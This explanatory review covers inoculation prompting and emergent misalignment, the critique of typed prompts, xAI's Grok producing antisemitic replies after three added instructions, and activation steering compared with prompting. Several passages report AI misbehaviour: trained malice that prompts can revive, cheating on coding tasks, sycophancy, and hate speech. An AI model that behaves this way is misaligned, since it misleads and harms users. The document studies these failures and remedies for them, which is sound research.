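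A more accurate instruction, which asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, confined the persona better. It suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues warn against drawing a general rule from two instructions.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that most strongly revive a behaviour produce activations close to those of the training prompt, and that this similarity predicts a prompt's strength as a trigger better than similarity in wording does. This could explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes works as a trigger, since it may share many of the training prompt's words and activations.

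Researchers have tried to avoid accidental triggers by replacing an ordinary instruction with an invented word. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), related English words still acted as triggers. The misalignment rate on questions similar to the training data was 0.21 by default, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox and 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) had more success with tasks that involve cheating, but on one coding task, describing the cheating in the prompt still revived it in two of three models. The method failed on two other tasks.

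How a model is trained also affects how strong the triggers are. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When it was then asked unrelated questions with the exact training prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The second condition is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers.

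Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning for its Claude models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues summarise, found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. They tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figures do not measure how the models behave with it.

### Why did the goblins spread?

The goblin references learned with the Nerdy prompt also appeared without it, while the malice learned with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" mostly appeared only with that prompt. One likely reason is that the second prompt names the trait and the first, as far as OpenAI has published it, does not. A request for playful language makes jokes likely but may not make goblins likely, so training can still change the model a lot. The insecure code result also fits this explanation, since the "malicious, evil" prompt does not mention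 code and the habit of writing insecure code persisted without the prompt.

Reused answers may also have contributed. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) deliberately paired some answers that showed the unwanted trait with prompts that did not ask for it, and the trait leaked more at every error rate tested. If OpenAI reused answers about goblins without the Nerdy prompt, it would have made the same kind of error by accident.

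Another possible reason is a lack of contrasting examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, with no inoculation prompt. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of general questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. The ordinary conversation was apparently enough to tie the bad behaviour to code. Training on goblin-free answers without the Nerdy prompt might likewise have confined the goblins to that prompt, but OpenAI's account does not show how much of the training data was of this kind.

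Reinforcement learning is probably not the whole explanation for the contrast between the cases, since Anthropic's results show that inoculation can work in reinforcement learning. The contrast is also a matter of degree. Goblins still appeared about 78 times as often with the Nerdy prompt as without it, and inoculated models still misbehave occasionally without a trigger.

Researchers have started to study this spread in controlled experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) uses a "Goblin" dataset and coding problems that reward cheating, and compares behaviour under the training prompt with behaviour under many others. A researcher could separate the explanations for OpenAI's case by training four copies of one model with the same Nerdy reward, two with the original prompt and two with a version that also asks for goblins. In each pair, one copy would learn from reused answers that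 keep their prompt and the other from reused answers without it. Counting goblins in replies to questions asked without a persona prompt would show whether the wording of the prompt or the reuse of answers matters more.

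## Are typed prompts a poor way to control a model?

When GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins, OpenAI added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt. Typed instructions are often the first remedy because anyone can write them and they take effect immediately. But some researchers who study how people use computers consider such instructions a poor way to control a model, and two of them, Meredith Ringel Morris and Linus Lee, have argued this in detail.

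Their criticism is strongest for small adjustments to a single trait, such as making a letter slightly more formal without changing anything else. It is weaker for requests with a lot of specific content, which words express well. Some of the faults they describe come from the model's training or from the plain text box people type in, so a different interface could fix part of the problem while still using words.

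### Prompts and natural language

Morris (2024), in *Prompting Considered Harmful*, calls prompting "a poor user interface for generative AI systems" and wants developers to phase it out. She says prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models, then became the standard interface for everyone else.

Morris argues that a prompt resembles natural language but lacks much of what makes conversation work. When two people talk, they use tone and circumstances as well as words to work out what the other wants, and they ask if something is unclear. Many successful prompts would puzzle a human listener. One of her examples, for an image generator, joins "white fender Stratocaster" to "explosion of thick fire smoke paint ink" with double colons and ends with a string of settings. She adds that models react to changes in spelling, punctuation and wording that would hardly affect a person's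 understanding.

Morris cites *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong, Hartmann and Yang, 2023) as evidence that this confuses ordinary users. In that study, people who were not AI experts tried to design a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Their tool let them test prompts systematically, but they mostly tried ideas as they occurred to them and generalized from too few replies. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would. The study dates from the time of GPT-3, so it is better evidence about people's habits than about how well current models follow instructions.

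Image prompts have since moved towards plain language. Black Forest Labs now tells users to describe the finished picture, and some systems use a language model to expand a short request before generating the image. DALL-E 3 and Gemini sometimes rewrote prompts this way when Morris was writing, and she treats it as further evidence that people find prompts hard to write. Such rewriting lets users write ordinary sentences, but Morris objects that they may be unable to see or control it.

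Typed prompts are still a weak way to control a model when it lacks context that the user takes for granted. A chat model can ask for clarification, but it may guess instead. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions when they asked for its own. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the model inferred from questions such as "What do you think?" that it should agree with xAI or Musk. Few people would understand the question that way. xAI corrected the behaviour by changing the system prompt.

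Preventing a misunderstanding may also work better than correcting it over several messages. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) cites work by Laban and colleagues (2025) in which one long prompt was more effective than a conversation of several turns.

Morris's claim about wording needs some qualification, because Hua and colleagues found that rigid scoring had exaggerated the effect of rewording on average accuracy. Rewording could still change single answers. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, and models released in 2026 may be more stable.

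Making a model less sensitive to small changes in a prompt can also make it less flexible. Holtzman and Tan point to evidence that instruction tuning had both effects. A model that treats every phrasing alike might miss differences that the user intended.

Morris lists true natural-language interfaces among the desirable alternatives, so her objection is not to language itself. If models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of a request and responded to unclear requests with clarifying questions, typed prompts would largely meet her standard.

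### Prompt-hacking

Morris also worries about research that relies on prompts. In psychology, some published results failed to replicate because researchers had tried many analyses and reported the ones that reached statistical significance, a practice known as p-hacking. She uses "prompt-hacking" for similar habits in AI research, which a researcher may fall into without noticing:

- trying dozens or hundreds of prompts and reporting only those that gave the desired result
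- not checking whether slight changes to a successful prompt alter the result
- not checking whether the prompt works on other models, on later versions or on repeated runs

The first habit can produce false positives. If a researcher runs independent tests of 100 useless prompts at the usual 5% significance level, at least one prompt will almost certainly appear to work.

The third problem appears in research on personas, where most of the papers Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed tested only OpenAI models. Morris proposes that journals require authors to report their exact prompts, how they produced them and which they discarded. She also suggests registering prompts before an experiment, as psychologists register hypotheses. Panossian came close to this when he preregistered the criteria for his layout experiment.

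Holtzman and Tan, replying to Morris, argue that it is a mistake to treat the prompt as an obstacle to measuring the model itself. A language model alone only defines probabilities, and it needs a prompt and a method for choosing tokens to answer questions. If a better prompt gives a better result, the combined system has that ability, just as a program's speed depends on both the program and the hardware. They conclude that the real problem is too little prompt optimisation.

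This is a good argument against the idea that a test should use one universal prompt, but it does not address unreported failures. The best of 100 prompts may have scored highest by luck, so it still needs to be tested on new questions.

### Steering from the back seat

Linus Lee, who has designed experimental tools for reading and writing, is more concerned with what a user can do to a text. In his 2023 conference talk *The Hidden Life of Embeddings*, Lee, then at the software company Notion, compared prompting to steering a car from the back seat with a pool noodle. The person has some influence, but several layers lie between the action and the result. Lee said he expected this barrier to remain even as models got better at understanding prompts.

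He is right that prompts are indirect, since they can affect an answer only through tokens and the computations that follow. But indirect control can still work well. A manager who asks a competent assistant to write a letter doesn't directly control any of the words and may still get the right letter. Prompts have four specific defects that are more useful to examine than their indirectness.

One problem is that users can't precisely control how strongly a prompt affects the output. In *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), Lee writes that a user can't smoothly "dial up" the specificity of a prompt or "tune out" a topic. Someone who wants a job application to sound a little more formal could ask for "slightly more formal", "more formal" or "very formal", but can't tell how much the results will differ. The last two might produce nearly the same application, just as stronger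 expressions of emotion made little further difference in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

This defect doesn't apply to properties that people can count, such as length, because a user can already ask for 20 words. Lee's 2023 demonstration included a length control. His software turned a sentence about a novel into a list of 2,048 numbers, moved the list along a direction associated with shorter text and turned it back into a shorter sentence. The case for a slider is stronger for sentiment, which Lee also demonstrated, because sentiment has no familiar unit.

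Typed prompts also don't show users their options. Wattenberger points out in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that a chat box looks the same as a search box, a login form or a credit card field, so each user has to learn what works. Stable Diffusion users had this problem with keywords. The most popular ones were far from the best in Pavlichenko and Ustalov's test, but the empty text box didn't show users that better ones existed.

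Morris suggests menus and templates for some users, because people find it easier to recognise an option than to recall one. In *Synthesizer for thought* (2024), Lee imagines a control that spreads out alternative versions of a sentence like a hand of cards. But he acknowledges that a model's space of meanings has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and that people struggle with more than three or four. Useful options would be almost as hard to find on a panel with thousands of sliders as they are with an empty prompt box.

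A third defect is that a prompt can change traits the user didn't mean to change. A user who adds a role such as "data scientist" may want only more expertise, but Ji and colleagues found that the model may then break explicit rules more often. Being a data scientist doesn't make a person worse at keeping to a word limit. Lee claims that features inside a model combine much more cleanly than written instructions do, but when he added the vector for a beach photograph to a portrait, the beach did not appear.

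Finally, a user cannot reliably undo a change. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write like a pirate and, five messages later, tells it to write normally again. The new instruction adds text but removes none, so attention heads can still draw on the old instruction and every pirate answer. Deleting those messages would remove their influence, but the user still might not get the same answers as before, because software often picks tokens at random and, as Morris notes, developers frequently update their models.

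### Three lines in Grok's instructions

Side effects can be much more serious than a missed word limit. In July 2025, the Grok chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and criticised what it called the "disproportionate" representation of Jews in Hollywood, The Brussels Times reported in *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model*.

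xAI published an explanation a few days later, and *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces it at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July changed software that ran before the chatbot and accidentally added eleven outdated instructions to its input. The company noticed the offensive replies the next morning and disabled the chatbot on X at about 3.13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

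xAI blamed three of the eleven instructions. Willison (2025) quotes this part of the statement. The three lines told Grok to:

- speak bluntly, without worrying about whether politically correct people take offence
- match its reply to the tone, context and language of the post
- answer as a human would and "keep it engaging", without repeating information from the post

xAI says it identified these lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation means removing one part of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. Here, that would mean deleting an instruction, giving Grok the same posts again and comparing the replies. Its statement includes no figures from these tests.

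According to xAI, the lines sometimes led Grok to set aside its core values to make a reply engaging. They also made it reinforce opinions already in a thread, including hate speech. The second effect fits how conditioning works, since the earlier posts are part of the text the model continues. An instruction to match their tone makes a hateful reply to a hateful post more probable.

Two of the three lines are about how to reply and do not mention politics. xAI did not blame the instruction that called Grok "maximally based" (internet slang for not caring what others think) or the one that told it not to defer to mainstream authority or media. Someone reading the list before the update might well have worried more about these two instructions.

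The lines may also have worked only in combination. Suppose neither the line about offence nor the line about tone causes hateful replies on its own, but both together do. Removing either would stop the behaviour, so an ablation would identify each as a cause. To separate their effects, xAI would have to test all the combinations. Three lines have only 2³ = 8 combinations, but eleven have 2¹¹ = 2,048. In its statement, xAI did not say which combinations it tried.

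xAI also describes the cause as independent of the underlying language model. The timing and the ablations support the claim that the added text set off the behaviour, but another model might have reacted differently to the same text. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* is sceptical of the company's explanation and notes that outsiders know little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told PolitiFact that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, which can be full of misinformation. Researchers could test the model's role by giving the same eleven instructions and the same threads to several other models.

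Mahadevan also said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". This does not necessarily contradict the persona experiments, in which a sentence about expertise barely changed average accuracy on exam questions. The Grok instructions changed tone and willingness to offend, which requires no new knowledge. The setting also mattered, because hostile threads contained hateful language for Grok to copy when it followed the instruction about tone.

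Conflicts between instructions may also have contributed. After Grok brought up "white genocide" in May 2025, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech told 404 Media that models can act unpredictably when hidden instructions contradict other instructions from the platform or the user. In July, the added instructions were to be engaging and match the tone of each post, while Grok's usual instructions were to give truthful and helpful answers.

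xAI normally tests a model together with its system prompt before release. Since the old instructions came in through a separate piece of software, those tests probably did not cover the text that Grok finally received. The undo, at least, was simple. The company deleted the added instructions and ran simulations of the threads that had triggered the offensive replies, which it says confirmed the fix. Deleting a line from a system prompt is more dependable than telling a chatbot to stop, because the line no longer forms part of the input.

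### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan, of the University of Chicago, defend prompting as a way to study models. They compare a language model, which is trained rather than programmed, to a complex organism, and prompting to behavioural science. They distinguish prompt engineering, which searches for the wording that works best on one task, often without trying to explain why, from prompt science, which varies the input to find regularities in the output. Prompt science produces claims that an experiment could refute, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

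McCoy and colleagues (2024), whose work Holtzman and Tan describe, used this approach to study shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. Without examining any activations, they found that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding with it. The model also did well with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and much worse with others. A general procedure for shifting letters would work about equally well for every shift, so the pattern suggests that the model relied heavily on examples from its training data.

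Holtzman and Tan count sensitivity to wording as an advantage, because researchers can vary small details of a prompt to discover what influences a model. They suggest that a model with little context draws as much information as it can from such details. A comma that may seem meaningless to a person could be informative because, in the training data, a well-placed comma might have gone with an 80% chance of a correct answer and a badly placed one with 40% (their figures are hypothetical). This explanation is close to the source-inference hypothesis, and it too would still have to be checked against the training data.

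The defence works better for research than for everyday use. Scientists can learn from how a model's output changes when a comma is added or removed, but that sensitivity doesn't help someone who wants a reliable summary. Holtzman and Tan accept that brittle prompts make control harder for users, so they and Morris disagree less about the facts than about which purpose matters.

One of their arguments does apply to control. They say language has "productive vagueness", meaning that people can state a request as precisely or as loosely as they understand it. "Think step by step" works without anyone having to define a direction in activation space. Words can also express requests for which nobody has built a slider. Controls for formality and length would help little with a request such as: "Explain this contract to my father, who distrusts banks, and begin with the clause that lets him cancel."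 Lee himself writes that prompts can be very expressive.

Developers also use written instructions to make lasting changes to a model. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Holtzman and Tan give as an example, a model criticises and then revises its own answers according to a list of principles written in ordinary sentences. Training on the revised answers then changes the model's weights.

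### Language, the model or the text box?

The four defects have different sources, so they need different remedies.

| Defect | Main source | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No scale of degree | Language, for traits without a unit | Numbers where possible, otherwise examples or a slider |
| No view of the options | The text box | Menus, templates, previews |
| Side effects on other traits | The model | Different training, and tests of the complete prompt |
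| No dependable undo | Mostly the text box | Deleting old messages, saved versions, a fixed model version |

Language also contributes to side effects, because a phrase like "data scientist" has many associations and the user may want only one. But the model's training determines which traits change together, and unwanted traits can appear even when nobody changes a prompt. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against such descriptions, reports that OpenAI attributed the change to how it had weighted feedback signals in training.

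ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality shows that a better interface alone can make an option visible and easy to turn off. The model still received only words, though, and the setting did not prevent side effects such as the goblins.

A developer could build a formality slider the same way. Each of its five positions would insert a different sentence into the prompt, chosen by testing how formal the answers were on average. This would give users a scale without requiring access to the model's activations. The developer would have to repeat the tests after every model update, and a sentence that works on average could still fail on a particular letter.

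## Does acting on a model's internals control it better than words do?

In May 2024, Anthropic put a modified version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. The company had amplified a feature in the model's activations that is normally active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

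This is the best-known example of steering. It shows that changing the activations can have a strong and recognisable effect, but not that steering controls a model better than a prompt does. In direct comparisons, written instructions have usually been better at getting a topic into a text without making the text worse. Results for character traits are more mixed.

### What Anthropic amplified

The feature came from a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024). The feature was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. In one experiment, the researchers clamped the feature, holding it at ten times its highest recorded value whatever the input, and the model identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic does not give the strength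 it used for the public version.

Another feature was active on errors in computer code. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model responded to a correct program with an invented error message. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. The prompt was the same with and without clamping, so these results show that the feature helps determine whether the model treats code as faulty.

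The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits best when the feature is very active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a typical passage that activates the feature was rated irrelevant to the bridge in Anthropic's own scoring. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that weak activations are less specific, but argue that strong ones influence behaviour most. A feature's name may still be a poor guide to the effect of a small adjustment.

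Anthropic called the change "precise" and "surgical" and contrasted it with a system prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge. The change was precise in that it altered a single feature, but it affected the model's replies very broadly. In Willison's blog post *Golden Gate Claude*, the model's first suggestion for a pet pelican's name was "Golden Gate". An assistant that answers unrelated requests this way is less useful, though Anthropic published no measurement of how much less at the time.

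### How much steering is too much?

Steering lets a researcher adjust a trait by degrees, setting the strength to 1, 1.1 or −3, which typed prompts can't do for most traits. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this scale on 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most related to social bias or political views. Accuracy on MMLU was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. At extreme strengths, the model sometimes became unusable.

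The damage probably has several causes. One is that most transformers rescale an activation to a standard length before each layer uses it, so a large addition shrinks the rest of the activation. Suppose the prompt produces an activation of length 10, and a researcher adds a vector of length s at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original part is 10 ÷ √(10² + s²) of the size it would have been without the addition.

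| Length of the added vector | Size of the original part after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 40 | 24% |

The original part contains information about the question, the grammar of the sentence and what the model has already written. With only a quarter of it left, later layers receive much less of that information. The steered activation may also be unlike any that occurred in training.

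Repetition can make this worse. If steering makes the word "yoga" more probable, each "yoga" the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, which makes another "yoga" even more probable. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), moderate steering of a Gemma model produced a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica. Slightly stronger steering produced a song title that consisted of "Yoga" over and over.

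Even moderate steering can have side effects. Anthropic found that raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased a measure of gender bias by 10% and one of age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion changed answers about immigration by 21.6 points, while a feature labelled as about immigration changed them by 3.9. The labels describe the texts on which a feature is active, which may not match its effect on answers.

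Goyal and Daumé recommend testing for three kinds of side effect: damage to fluency and unrelated abilities, changes in closely related behaviour, and failures under new conditions. In their example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests could keep its MMLU score and still become too willing to answer harmful ones, so a general benchmark would miss the problem.

### Comparisons with a written instruction

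Bhalla and colleagues compared steering with simply asking the model to talk about a topic. They used ten easily detected topics, such as coffee, chess and snow, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" Software checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens, and another model rated the text's coherence.

The logit lens and a refined version of it, the tuned lens, were the most successful of several methods tested for changing the activations. The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the matrix that normally produces the final token scores. This shows which tokens the activation already makes likely. A researcher can then raise the score of "coffee" and convert the result back into an activation. The logit lens got the topic into about 50% of the texts and the tuned lens into about 60%, while keeping the texts nearly as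 coherent as normal. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors did worse.

All these methods did worse than prompting on Gemma2-2b, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, the three models where Bhalla and colleagues could compare them. Prompting was not feasible on the fourth model, GPT2-small, because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Prompting's advantage therefore depends on post-training. Prompting also generally did better on three harder tasks: religious references, gendered language and writing in French. One steered text on a religious theme made the nonsensical claim that the piano "is actually a Christian Muslim".

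Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran a larger comparison on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They took 500 concepts for each of four settings, two layers in each model. For each concept, a language model wrote a prompt asking for it, and the model under test then answered ordinary requests with that prompt or with steering. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

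overall = 3 ÷ (1 ÷ concept + 1 ÷ relevance + 1 ÷ fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent answer that is all about the bridge and ignores the question gets 2, 0 and 2, so it scores 0 overall, although its ordinary average would be 1.33.

The next table gives the average scores. LoReFT and LoRA fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single steering direction on example answers. The difference-in-averages method uses the same kind of subtraction that produces a persona vector.

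| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved most with the larger model, while the steering methods hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting as models improve. Steering also had a fairly good chance to do well, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the requests and measured it on the other half.

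Some of the poor results for autoencoders come from choosing the wrong features. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as referring to coffee sometimes responded to beans, and Wu and colleagues note that their automatic labels often missed abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using supervised examples, and report AxBench scores close to LoRA's. That is a large improvement, but LoRA averaged 0.62 in the original test and prompting 0.89, so matching LoRA would probably still leave autoencoders behind prompts.

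In a smaller comparison, *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested Auto Steer, a feature-steering method from the interpretability company Goodfire, against ordinary prompt engineering and found that steering significantly reduced the text's coherence. In a few preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting and feature steering were about equally effective and had comparable side effects.

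These tests mostly measure whether a method can make a named topic appear, which is easy to request in words. They do not measure whether it can make a letter slightly more formal without changing anything else, the kind of task for which critics such as Lee consider prompts weakest. Steering may also be more useful when the input text itself encourages unwanted behavior. For example, activation capping reduced harmful answers to prompts written to defeat safety training.

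### How examples and steering combine

A prompt and a steering vector may affect the same probabilities in different ways. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose a formula that covers both. They tested it with prompts containing up to 128 example exchanges, in which an assistant answered questions as a particular persona would. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The questions were yes-or-no questions about whether a statement was something the model would say.

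The formula starts from Bayes' rule, like the source-inference hypothesis. The odds of a persona are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. According to the rule, the odds after the examples equal the odds before them multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds = log prior odds + log strength of evidence

Bigelow and colleagues assume that each new example adds a little less evidence than the one before. They also assume that the model represents the persona as a direction, so that moving along the direction changes the log odds by a constant amount per step, whatever the prompt. This gives:

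log odds = a × m + b + γ × Nᵏ

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and b is the starting log odds. The numbers a and γ measure how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples. The exponent k, which the paper writes as 1 − α, reflects the declining value of each example. The probability of answering as the persona follows from the odds:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds))

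The two answers are equally likely when the log odds are 0, which happens at this number of examples:

N* = (−(a × m + b) ÷ γ)^(1 ÷ k)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and k = 0.5, so that Nᵏ is the square root of N.

| Steering strength m | Probability of the persona's answer after 16 examples | Examples needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 64 |
| 0 | 12% | 36 |
| 1 | 50% | 16 |
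| 2 | 88% | 4 |

Steering towards the persona reduces the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increases that number. Equal steps in steering strength need not produce equal changes in behaviour. In the table, the step from −1 to 0 adds 10 percentage points, and each of the next two adds 38.

The formula matched the experiments well. With Llama-3.1-8B, its predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues had not used to fit it. The predicted and measured numbers of examples needed to make the persona's answer the more likely one had a correlation of 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a task without personas in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

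This is a more demanding test than fitting a curve to data already collected, but the researchers fitted the formula to each persona separately. It can predict the effect of an untested strength for a persona it was fitted to, but not how a new persona would behave. It also describes averages over many questions, so individual answers can differ from its predictions.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence. The two effects add in log odds, which supports the claim that steering and examples can substitute for each other, within limits. This does not establish the interpretation, because steering could add the same constant to the log odds if it were treated as evidence. It also does not show that examples and steering use the same components inside the model.

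The equivalence has only been shown for a narrow kind of control. The formula compares one concept with its absence, whereas a request to explain a contract to a particular reader involves many choices. The experiments used examples rather than instructions such as "You are a lawyer", and tested only one way of computing the steering vector. The formula also failed at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on another small model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Three of the seven researchers list Goodfire among their affiliations, so independent tests on larger models would be valuable.

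### Prompts found with the help of a direction

Since prompts and steering can move the same activations, a researcher can use a direction to search for better words. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, introduced two such methods, RESGA and SAEGA. Both look for a short prompt that moves the activations away from an unwanted trait:

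1. Compute a direction for the trait. RESGA subtracts two averages, as for a persona vector. SAEGA combines the 20 autoencoder features that differ most between examples with and without the trait.
2. Start with 100 prompts of eight tokens each, either random or based on a sentence such as "Please answer honestly".
3. Add each prompt to a batch of questions and calculate how far the activation at the last token points along the direction.
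4. Use the gradient of this result to choose promising replacement tokens.
5. Keep the best prompts and repeat, up to 1,000 times.

The search tries to maximise this score:

score = −(e · v) ÷ ‖e‖ − λ × average surprise

Here e is the activation, ‖e‖ is its length and v is the direction of the trait. A token's surprise is −log P, the same quantity as the loss in fine-tuning. A larger λ therefore favours prompts to which the model assigns higher probability.

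Saini and colleagues tested the prompts on sycophancy, false answers and a preference for short-term rewards. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers. ProTeGi is an existing method in which a language model, here GPT-4o, criticises and rewrites the prompt without using activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
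| Prompt written by a person | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Steering vector | 54.5% | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| ProTeGi | 54.8% | 56.1% | 71.5% |
| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |

The main result in the paper's summary, a fall in sycophancy from 79.24% to 49.90%, matches SAEGA's average for Llama and Qwen. With Gemma included, the average falls from 80.2% to 56.8% under SAEGA and to 54.4% under RESGA.

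The table also directly compares steering with an ordinary prompt. Steering did much better on Llama, the prompt did better on Qwen, and neither helped much on Gemma. Averaged over all three traits and models, the rate of unwanted answers was 56.1% with steering, 55.5% with the prompt, and 62.4% with neither. For these traits, the choice of model mattered more than the choice between steering and prompting.

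A sycophantic model agrees with the user too often, and one that always contradicts the user scores 0%. A score near 50% means the model no longer favours either side, but because each question has two options, a model that guesses would also score about 50%. If users are right on half of 100 questions, a model that knows every answer agrees with them 50 times, and so, on average, does one that guesses. Saini and colleagues describe SAEGA's results as statistically indistinguishable from random choice. To show that the model judges the questions better, they would also have to measure how often it chooses the correct answer.

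Some of RESGA's prompts clearly exploit the multiple-choice format. They contain the letter "b", and the sycophantic option was often labeled "(A)". Saini and colleagues attribute these prompts' effect to attention heads that copy earlier tokens, which makes "B" a more likely answer. Such a prompt can lower the sycophancy score without changing how the model responds to a user's opinion in conversation.

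Many of the prompts make no sense to a person. One prompt against false answers was "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena", and others mixed fragments of several languages with computer code. The surprise term measures only how probable the tokens are for the model, so it does not guarantee readability. The most effective prompts tended to be the least fluent. Searches that started from ordinary sentences gave more readable results. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." scored 71.15%, and the search turned it into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", which scored 51.72%. A reader would have little reason to expect a difference of almost 20 points between them.

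The direction seems to matter. When Saini and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the resulting prompts barely changed sycophancy. But the advantage over text-only search is small. Averaged over all traits and models, unwanted answers fell to 45.8% with RESGA, 46.4% with SAEGA and 47.4% with ProTeGi, a text-only search that also works on models whose activations are inaccessible.

SAEGA's prompts may avoid some of the damage caused by strong steering with an added vector, because a prompt acts through the model's normal computations. Without intervention, about 50 autoencoder features were active per token. SAEGA's prompts kept the number between 50 and 60, while direct steering raised it to more than 150, which suggests an unusual internal state.

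### Sliders, feature controls and displays

Image generators have had a numerical control, the guidance scale, for years. But it adjusts the influence of the whole prompt, so it cannot make a portrait slightly older without changing the lighting. Changing only the age would require a direction for age, like the ones Lee used for length and sentiment in text.

Feature controls for text models offer far more options. Neuronpedia, a website that Bhalla and colleagues used, lets people search the labelled features of several open models. The user still has to trust a feature's label and find a safe strength for it.

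Steering is only partly easier to undo than a prompt instruction. A developer can set the steering strength to zero, and the vector no longer affects new activations. But answers written under steering remain in the conversation, as the pirate answers did, so if someone had turned off the bridge feature halfway through a conversation with Golden Gate Claude, the model might still have mentioned the bridge a few more times.

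Another kind of interface would show users what is happening inside a model and let them decide how to respond. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), whose probes Bhalla and colleagues reused, designed a dashboard that makes part of a chatbot's internal state visible and adjustable. Work on personas from 2026 suggests a further use. For example, a chat window could show the model's position on the Assistant Axis and alert the user when a long conversation has moved it far from its default persona. The warning would be rough, because that position only moderately predicts harmful answers.

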